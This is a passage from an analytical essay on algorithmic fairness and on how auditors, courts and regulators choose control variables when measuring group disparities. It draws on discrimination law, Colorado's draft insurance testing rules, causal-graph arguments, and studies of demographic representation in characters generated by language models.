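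European courts also have no single way to measure a disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the court considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. Women were 89% as likely as men to be protected and 38% more likely to be unprotected (31.1% against 22.6%), so the difference looks larger by the second measure. The court thought the figures did not appear to show a considerable difference.

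Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed conditional demographic disparity as a common first measure. It looks at a group's share of both the people accepted and the people rejected, so a company can't pick whichever side looks better. Companies and claimants would report the same statistic, and a judge would then decide whether the disparity was lawful. Wachter and colleagues want courts to choose the conditioning variable in each case, so the comparison could still vary between cases.

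Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tried the measure without a court, using their arbitrarily chosen variables. For the COMPAS data, they conditioned on prior convictions, then trained a model to bring black and white defendants closer to demographic parity. In the results for race, 1 means parity:

| | Demographic parity | Conditional demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.89 | 0.80 |
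| Predictions before correction | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Predictions after correction | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The correction made the predictions fairer by one measure and less fair by the other. A court that accepted prior convictions as a reason for different treatment would probably object to the correction, but one that thought the convictions reflected heavier policing of black neighbourhoods might welcome it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues leave the choice between the two measures to decision-makers.

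Their results for income are harder to interpret. Before any correction, the ratio for gender was 0.47 for demographic parity and 0.13 after conditioning on education. They interpret the difference between the two ratios as the part of the gap that education explains. But 0.13 is further from parity than 0.47, so conditioning on education appears to increase the disparity.

The two ratios also measure different things. If an employer accepts 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.89. Women are 47% of those accepted and 67% of those rejected, and the ratio of those shares is 0.71. An explanatory variable can't account for the difference between 0.89 and 0.71, because neither ratio is conditioned on one. Measuring how much education explains requires comparing conditional demographic disparity with the same measure before conditioning.

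### Lists of controls written in advance

A legislature can specify the comparison before any dispute begins. The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 compares men and women who do equal work in the same establishment. This fixes two of the control variables, the work and the establishment, but a woman whose employer kept her out of a better-paid job needs a different statute to challenge that exclusion.

Insurance law has longer lists of the factors an insurer may use to set a price. Boonen and colleagues report that American health insurers may vary premiums by certain factors, including age and tobacco use, while Dutch and Swiss insurers may vary them only by the benefits offered and family composition. Boonen and colleagues distinguish these pricing factors from the shorter list of variables that an auditor may hold fixed when comparing groups, and they expect the auditor's list to differ between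 types of insurance.

Colorado has tried to write an auditor's list. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In 2023, the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers that use data such as credit scores, purchasing habits or social media. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out these steps:

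1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and location.
2. Compare approval rates and premiums between groups. The only permitted controls are policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant, if the gap in approval rates is under 5 percentage points, or if the premium for each $1,000 of cover is less than 5% above the average for all policies. The approval and premium tests are separate.
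4. Otherwise, run a regression of the insurer's decisions on all the variables it uses, first without estimated race and then with it. If the coefficient of any outside variable changes, that variable is unfairly discriminatory and the insurer has to fix the problem.

The draft says that insurers "may" account for the five controls, so an insurer could apparently choose among 32 combinations of them. Fixing the list in advance therefore doesn't always prevent an insurer from searching for a favourable result.

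The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, asked how the regulator had chosen the controls and why they did not include health history, which life insurers have always used. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a serious illness, and an insurer rejects 60% of ill applicants and 5% of everyone else, whatever their group. It then rejects 16% of the first group and 10.5% of the second. The 5.5-point gap triggers step 4, although the insurer treats equally healthy people alike. One could defend the short list of controls as a screening test, since it requires the insurer to explain a gap instead of letting it remove the gap at the start by adding controls.

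Step 4 is a poor way to assess that explanation because its regression predicts the insurer's decisions, not deaths, so it can't show whether a variable is relevant to the risk. The actuaries object that adding variables to a regression often changes the other coefficients, and the draft allows for no tolerance, so a change in the third decimal place would be enough to fail a credit score. But if the draft did allow a tolerance, and an algorithm made its decisions from the recorded variables alone, adding race to a regression that modeled those decisions correctly would hardly change the coefficients. An insurer that rejected everyone with a low credit score could then pass, even if the rule, like the diploma requirement at Duke Power, excluded many black applicants and credit scores had little to do with mortality.

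The American Council of Life Insurers circulated a rival draft in 2024. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the draft's flexibility but asked whether its formula would add control variables that the model's output already reflected.

Colorado has not adopted either draft, so the five controls are still a proposal that no insurer has to follow. The state does have a general rule on how insurers must govern their use of outside data and algorithms, which the regulator extended from life insurance to car and health insurance in 2025 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). That rule requires insurers to report on their testing, but the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from this reporting in 2024 and 2025 because there was no testing standard.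 The regulator reissued the bulletin in June 2026, and according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, all three types of insurer are now exempt until the regulator adopts a standard.

### Disparate impact after April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Private individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so nobody can now enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI against the bodies that the department funds.

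Title VII is harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, but they have less reason to expect a federal agency to help pay for experts and data. State laws such as Colorado's also remain.

The retreat affects which controls matter, because the two kinds of claim call for different comparisons. In a disparate-impact case, the employer must justify a criterion before it can count as a legitimate explanation. A disparate-treatment case asks whether the employer treated people differently because of race or sex, so a neutral criterion applied to everyone is normally a proper control. At Duke Power, the disparate-treatment comparison would control for diplomas and so hide the effect of the diploma requirement, which the disparate-impact comparison would reveal.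 An agency that pursues only disparate treatment will therefore accept many controls that it would once have made the employer defend. Job rank can still be a tainted control, but workers would have to show that the employer deliberately held people back because of race or sex.

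## Arguments that no general rule can choose the variables

The purpose of a decision, responsibility, need and the law each settle some cases and leave others to somebody's judgement. Perhaps nobody has found the right rule yet. But there is also an argument that one kind of rule, which would take data and a causal graph and return the list of permitted variables, cannot exist:

1. Data alone do not determine which causal story is true.
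2. A complete causal graph shows how an influence reaches a decision, but not whether the influence is acceptable.
3. Whether it is acceptable depends on the decision, on the institution that makes it and on disputed views of justice.
4. Therefore, no rule stated only in terms of data and a graph can choose the right variables in every case.

### From data to a causal story

Kilbertus and colleagues present two models that produce the same table by different processes, which supports the claim that data alone are not enough. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, makes the same point about exams. If one group gets a question wrong more often, the question may be badly written or the groups may differ in ability, and measures of association cannot identify the mechanism "even with unlimited data".

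In health research, a variable's causal role can depend on when it was measured. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that a person's socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because earlier history linked the two, while researchers often treat position in adulthood as a mediator. In a regression that includes socioeconomic position, the race coefficient therefore represents the whole effect of race in the first case and only part of it in the second.

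Experiments can settle some of these questions, as can knowing which event came first. But the argument would hold even if researchers knew the full causal graph, because it concludes that no general rule can choose the variables, including rules that use the graph.

### From a causal graph to a verdict

A rule can be treated as a function that takes data and a graph and returns a list of permitted variables, so it must return the same list for any two employers with the same data and graph. If the right lists for those employers differ, the rule is wrong about at least one of them. One such pair is therefore enough to show that no rule of this kind is right in every case.

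The translation agency and the warehouse may be one such pair, since the same graph could describe origin, language skills and hiring at both. Exams may provide another. Suppose a mathematics question uses complicated English, and among students of equal mathematical ability, 80% of native speakers and 60% of the others get it right. In a test of mathematics alone, reading skill should not count, so the gap is a fault in the question. In an entrance test for an engineering course taught in English, the examiners might want to measure reading skill too. The students, their answers and the arrows in the graph could be the same in both cases.

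Adding job performance to the graphs, as a defender of general rules might suggest, lets a rule get both cases right, but only if someone also specifies which node represents the purpose of the decision. An arrow then runs from language skills to performance at the agency but not at the warehouse, so the rule "permit whatever affects performance" gives the right answer in each case. The graph alone does not identify performance as the purpose. The health algorithm went wrong because it predicted costs instead of illness, and a graph containing both variables would not have shown which one the programme was for.

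It is also unclear when a graph is complete. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) compares two graphs of race and wages. One has a node for a worker's position in a racially divided labour market, and the other treats that division as part of how race affects wages. Suppose black workers earn $6,000 less than white workers, and $4,000 of this comes from their position in the labour market. The direct effect of race is then $2,000 in the first graph and $6,000 in the second, even if the analysts who drew them agree about every causal fact. If discrimination is equated with the direct effect, the amount of discrimination therefore depends on the graph. Naming the path to exclude removes the ambiguity, because the effect that does not pass through labour-market position is $2,000 whichever graph is used, but it doesn't explain why that path should be excluded.

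### Why the verdict depends on more than the graph

Which variables are allowable can depend on the institution being studied. In health research, access to care can be an allowable covariate in a study of clinicians but not in a study of the whole health system. The choice also depends on views of justice, even when the institution stays the same. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi on how two theories treat natural talent. Luck egalitarians would not accept talent as a justification for inequality, since nobody is responsible for their natural talent. A Rawlsian account can accept inequalities due to talent if social class at birth does not influence them and they benefit the least advantaged. A scholarship committee that knew exactly how talent affects its awards could therefore still be unsure whether to hold talent fixed.

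Knowing that a difference between groups began in injustice is not enough to decide whether to condition on it. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that such a history is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity to be the right standard, because it also matters what the decision distributes. Suppose past discrimination has left one group with more untreated heart disease. The difference in illness is unjust, but a hospital should still give that group more heart treatment, so the metric may condition on illness.

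The argument allows that one theory of justice may be correct even though people disagree about justice. It requires only that we cannot read the correct theory off the data or the graph. A rule could still work if it takes a statute, a purpose or a theory of justice as a further input, but the argument excludes a rule that gets every case right without any of these. Purely formal rules, such as "permit nothing" or "permit only the true outcome", will each sometimes give the wrong list.

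### Targets for people who do not exist

Zheng and colleagues study a case with no applicants to compare. They asked six language models to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States, 30 times per model. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on what the share is compared with. The last two columns of the table below give the excess or shortfall, in percentage points, for two hypothetical models.

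| Comparison | Share of women | Model that creates 90% women | Model that creates 40% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% | +57.0 | +7.0 |
| US residents | 49.8% | +40.2 | −9.8 |
| Equal shares for both sexes | 50.0% | +40.0 | −10.0 |

The six real models created too many women under all three comparisons, if any of these targets is appropriate. The three comparisons would give different results for a model that created 40% women.

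Zheng and colleagues argue that a distribution becomes a standard only when the evaluator has defended four choices: what to assess, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which data to use. For an ordinary request that names a job and a country, they choose the country's residents and weight them equally. They would use the current workforce's make-up only for purposes such as simulating that workforce, because the make-up reflects education, barriers to promotion and discrimination as well as anything that might justify it.

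They then collected 51,840 texts covering six jobs in 12 places. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average distance from the population targets for race, religion and sexual orientation was between 0.508 and 0.606. Measuring the same texts against equal shares for every category instead changed the distance in individual comparisons by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. It also changed the classification of 12.8% to 40.0% of the comparisons, after weighting, depending on how much deviation the researchers tolerated.

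Equal shares depend on how finely the categories are divided. If there are two religious categories, each gets half. If the census splits one of them into two denominations, each of the three categories gets a third, and the divided religion's total share rises from a half to two thirds even though it has gained no members. Under population shares, its total would not change. This is a reason to doubt equal shares, but it does not prove that residents are the right population to represent, which Zheng and colleagues explicitly assume.

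They draw a parallel with conditional parity, whose formula works with any choice of the conditioning variables Z and so cannot justify a particular choice. The justification has to come from something else, such as law or knowledge of the field. They do not take the parallel further because conditional parity concerns decisions about existing people, while their own targets concern invented people.

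### Can sex be separated from its effects?

The argument so far assumes that sex or race is one thing and the variables it influences are others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. Their target is *modularity*, the idea that one can change one causal mechanism in a graph and leave the rest as they were. With S for sex, D for department and Ŷ for admission, the Berkeley graph has two equations:

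D = f(S)

Ŷ = g(S, D)

To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst changes S while holding D fixed. This overrides the first equation and assumes that the second stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain their doubt with an analogy. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what being Catholic is, rather than a cause or effect of it, so the relation is *constitutive*. An individual Catholic can skip Sunday Mass, but if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. They think that, similarly, part of what it means to be male in our society is that people associate men with mathematics and more men apply to study it. If men and women applied equally, sex would have a different meaning, and committees might respond to it differently.

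They also argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of these social patterns. A committee that rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes do not affect a person's standing in society. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be odd in the same way. An analyst who excludes the social patterns to find the effect of "sex itself" may therefore exclude the reason that effect matters.

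Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018) that the main difficulty in changing somebody's race is knowing what the change would consist of, not making the change in practice.

The objection applies to the claim that any remaining gap is "the effect of sex, holding department fixed", not to the arithmetic of conditional parity. It is stronger when the question requires imagining a different society, such as what would happen if women across the country chose the same subjects as men, than when the question is how one committee would have treated one application under a different name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no test for which features constitute sex, and they accept that a moral theory of fair treatment would still be necessary. Their proposal therefore adds a question that cannot be answered from data, but provides no rule for choosing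 variables.

### More modest causal claims

In 2014, VanderWeele and Robinson proposed a way to interpret race coefficients without imagining a change in anyone's race. Under their interpretation, the coefficient represents the gap that would remain between two racial groups if they had the same socioeconomic distribution. The figures below are invented.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
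| Share who are poor | 60% | 20% |
| Ill, among the poor | 30% | 25% |
| Ill, among everyone else | 15% | 10% |
| Ill overall | 24% | 13% |

If only 20% of the black group were poor, its illness rate would be 18% (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15), and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 5. A simple regression that includes poverty would also give a race coefficient of 5 points. On the modest reading, this coefficient is the gap that would remain after equalizing poverty, not the effect of being black.

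The calculation assumes that poverty and illness have no other common cause within each group, and that the rates of illness among poor and non-poor people would stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such comparisons show whether a current practice is discriminatory. Phenomenal World also questions why race would work in the same way in a society where black and white people had equal incomes. This is a serious problem for a claim about the whole country, but less so for a programme that raises the incomes of a few thousand families, since it would barely alter what race means to anyone else. In either case, the calculation doesn't show whether the 6 points due to poverty are acceptable.

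Another option is to change only what a decision-maker sees. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that résumé studies manipulate a *signal* for race. The experimenter gives the applicant a name they would probably have had if they were of another race, and checks whether callbacks change. The name matters only because employers infer race from it. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which people in their survey did not perceive that way.

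Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of an artwork. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but someone can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. People value originals highly by social convention, yet authenticity is still distinct from the label. Race can likewise be socially constructed without being identical to the signals by which people recognize it.

The method works best when there are few signals. In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police could not see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity in daylight would be evidence that officers were using race. The method is less clear for a face-to-face encounter. Researchers restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many viewers disliked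 the male Clinton, partly because he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently in men and women, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. If an experimenter adjusts one gesture because people interpret it through gender, it is hard to know which others to adjust.

Even in a good signal study, researchers must decide what to hold equal. Résumé studies give the applicants equal qualifications but don't specify their pets or favourite colours. Phenomenal World points out that this choice reflects a moral view about which differences an employer may consider. Weinberger agrees that ignoring the path through qualifications is a normative assumption. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that assigning race to fictitious patients has been called a well-defined intervention, but that what counts as discrimination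 remains somewhat ambiguous.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep race itself as a cause. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and pecks at a crimson object. Crimson and red describe the same colour at two levels of detail, so they are not competing causes. The paper likewise treats race as a high-level description of facts such as appearance, ancestry and social position, and puts race and those facts in separate models. A function called an *alignment* specifies which combinations of facts correspond to which race. Nobody can change race without changing some of those facts, but this is no more of a problem than being unable to change red to blue without changing the shade.

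This works only if different ways of making the same change in race have roughly the same effect on the outcome. If changing a name reduced callbacks but changing a university did not, there would be no single effect of race to report. Researchers also need to defend the alignment, because if attending a historically black university partly constitutes race, an experimenter who holds education fixed has left out part of what they meant to vary. Mossé and colleagues say that their framework makes such judgements explicit but does not remove the need for them. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* takes a similar position. It accepts that tests of discrimination are possible, but criticizes studies of perceived race for relying on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, which researchers rarely defend.

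### Rules that work within a domain

A rule can be useful without working everywhere. In educational testing, Suk treats ability as a resolving variable, so a question is biased if students of equal ability do better or worse on it because of their group. Examiners can apply this rule to thousands of questions without debating justice each time, but they must first decide what the test should measure, as with the mathematics question.

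Other rules exclude some variables but don't determine which of the rest to condition on. Boonen and colleagues propose that a permitted variable in insurance must capture real differences in expected losses consistently across groups and must not act as a proxy for a protected attribute. A purchase that reveals a customer's race but doesn't predict claims fails both conditions. A credit score that predicts claims in every group but also correlates with race is a harder case, because the conditions don't specify how much correlation makes a variable a proxy. A causal graph can also exclude variables that the decision itself affects. For example, a bank can't justify rejecting an applicant by citing a bill the applicant failed to pay because of the rejection. A variable can meet all these conditions and still be objectionable.

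Regulators can also require insurers to list their control variables in advance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that New York's guidance lets insurers decide whether to test for racial gaps with or without control variables. The paper proposes basing the comparison on legitimate rating factors that the insurer has listed beforehand. This would prevent an insurer from choosing its controls after seeing which ones made the gap disappear, although the list could still be poorly chosen.

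The purpose of a decision settles many ordinary cases. It is enough to reject the diploma requirement at Duke Power, for example, without a full theory of justice. These cases are compatible with the argument against a general rule, because in each one people had agreed on a purpose before applying the rule. Cases are difficult when people disagree about the purpose, or when earlier discrimination has affected someone's ability to serve it.

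### Reporting several answers

If people can't agree on the variables, an auditor can report the gap under each set that somebody has defended. In the opioid trials, black patients received less methadone on average whether or not the researchers adjusted for clinical differences. People who disagree about which adjustment is right can still agree that there is a gap.

When all the sets give the same verdict, the choice among them does not affect it, but the verdict may still be wrong. The sets may all omit the same common cause, as every analysis of Berkeley by department and sex omits residence. They may also all use the same biased records, or miss people whom the police never stopped.

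When the results differ, the auditor can see which variable matters. At Berkeley, holding department fixed turns the shortfall of women into a surplus, so anyone who wants to settle the dispute should investigate how applicants chose departments. The two figures measure different things, so the range between them is not a margin of error, averaging them would be a mistake, and more data would not bring them together.

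Someone also has to choose which sets of variables to report. Ten candidate variables give 1,024 possible sets, and an auditor who tries enough of them can usually find one that makes a gap shrink or grow. Requiring a stated reason for each set would exclude many of them, but people would still argue over which reasons are good enough. That dispute is easier to settle than which single set to use, because readers can agree that a position is worth considering without agreeing with it.

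For demographic targets, Zheng and colleagues suggest reporting the spread across all those that survive criticism, and they show how large it can be. Let q be the distribution that a model produces, P₁ and P₂ two possible targets, and d a measure of distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Then

|d(q, P₁) − d(q, P₂)| ≤ d(P₁, P₂)

Changing the target can change the score by no more than the distance between the two targets. For the share of women among chief executives, switching the target from the resident population to equal shares can change the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, so there is little reason to argue about that choice. Switching from the current workforce to the resident population can change it by up to 16.8 points.

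A published range may be enough for a researcher, but a lender still has to decide whom to approve. In the example where women had much higher incomes than men, a lender that approves a larger share of people at higher incomes cannot satisfy both demographic parity and parity given income, so it has to choose which gap to close even if it publishes both.
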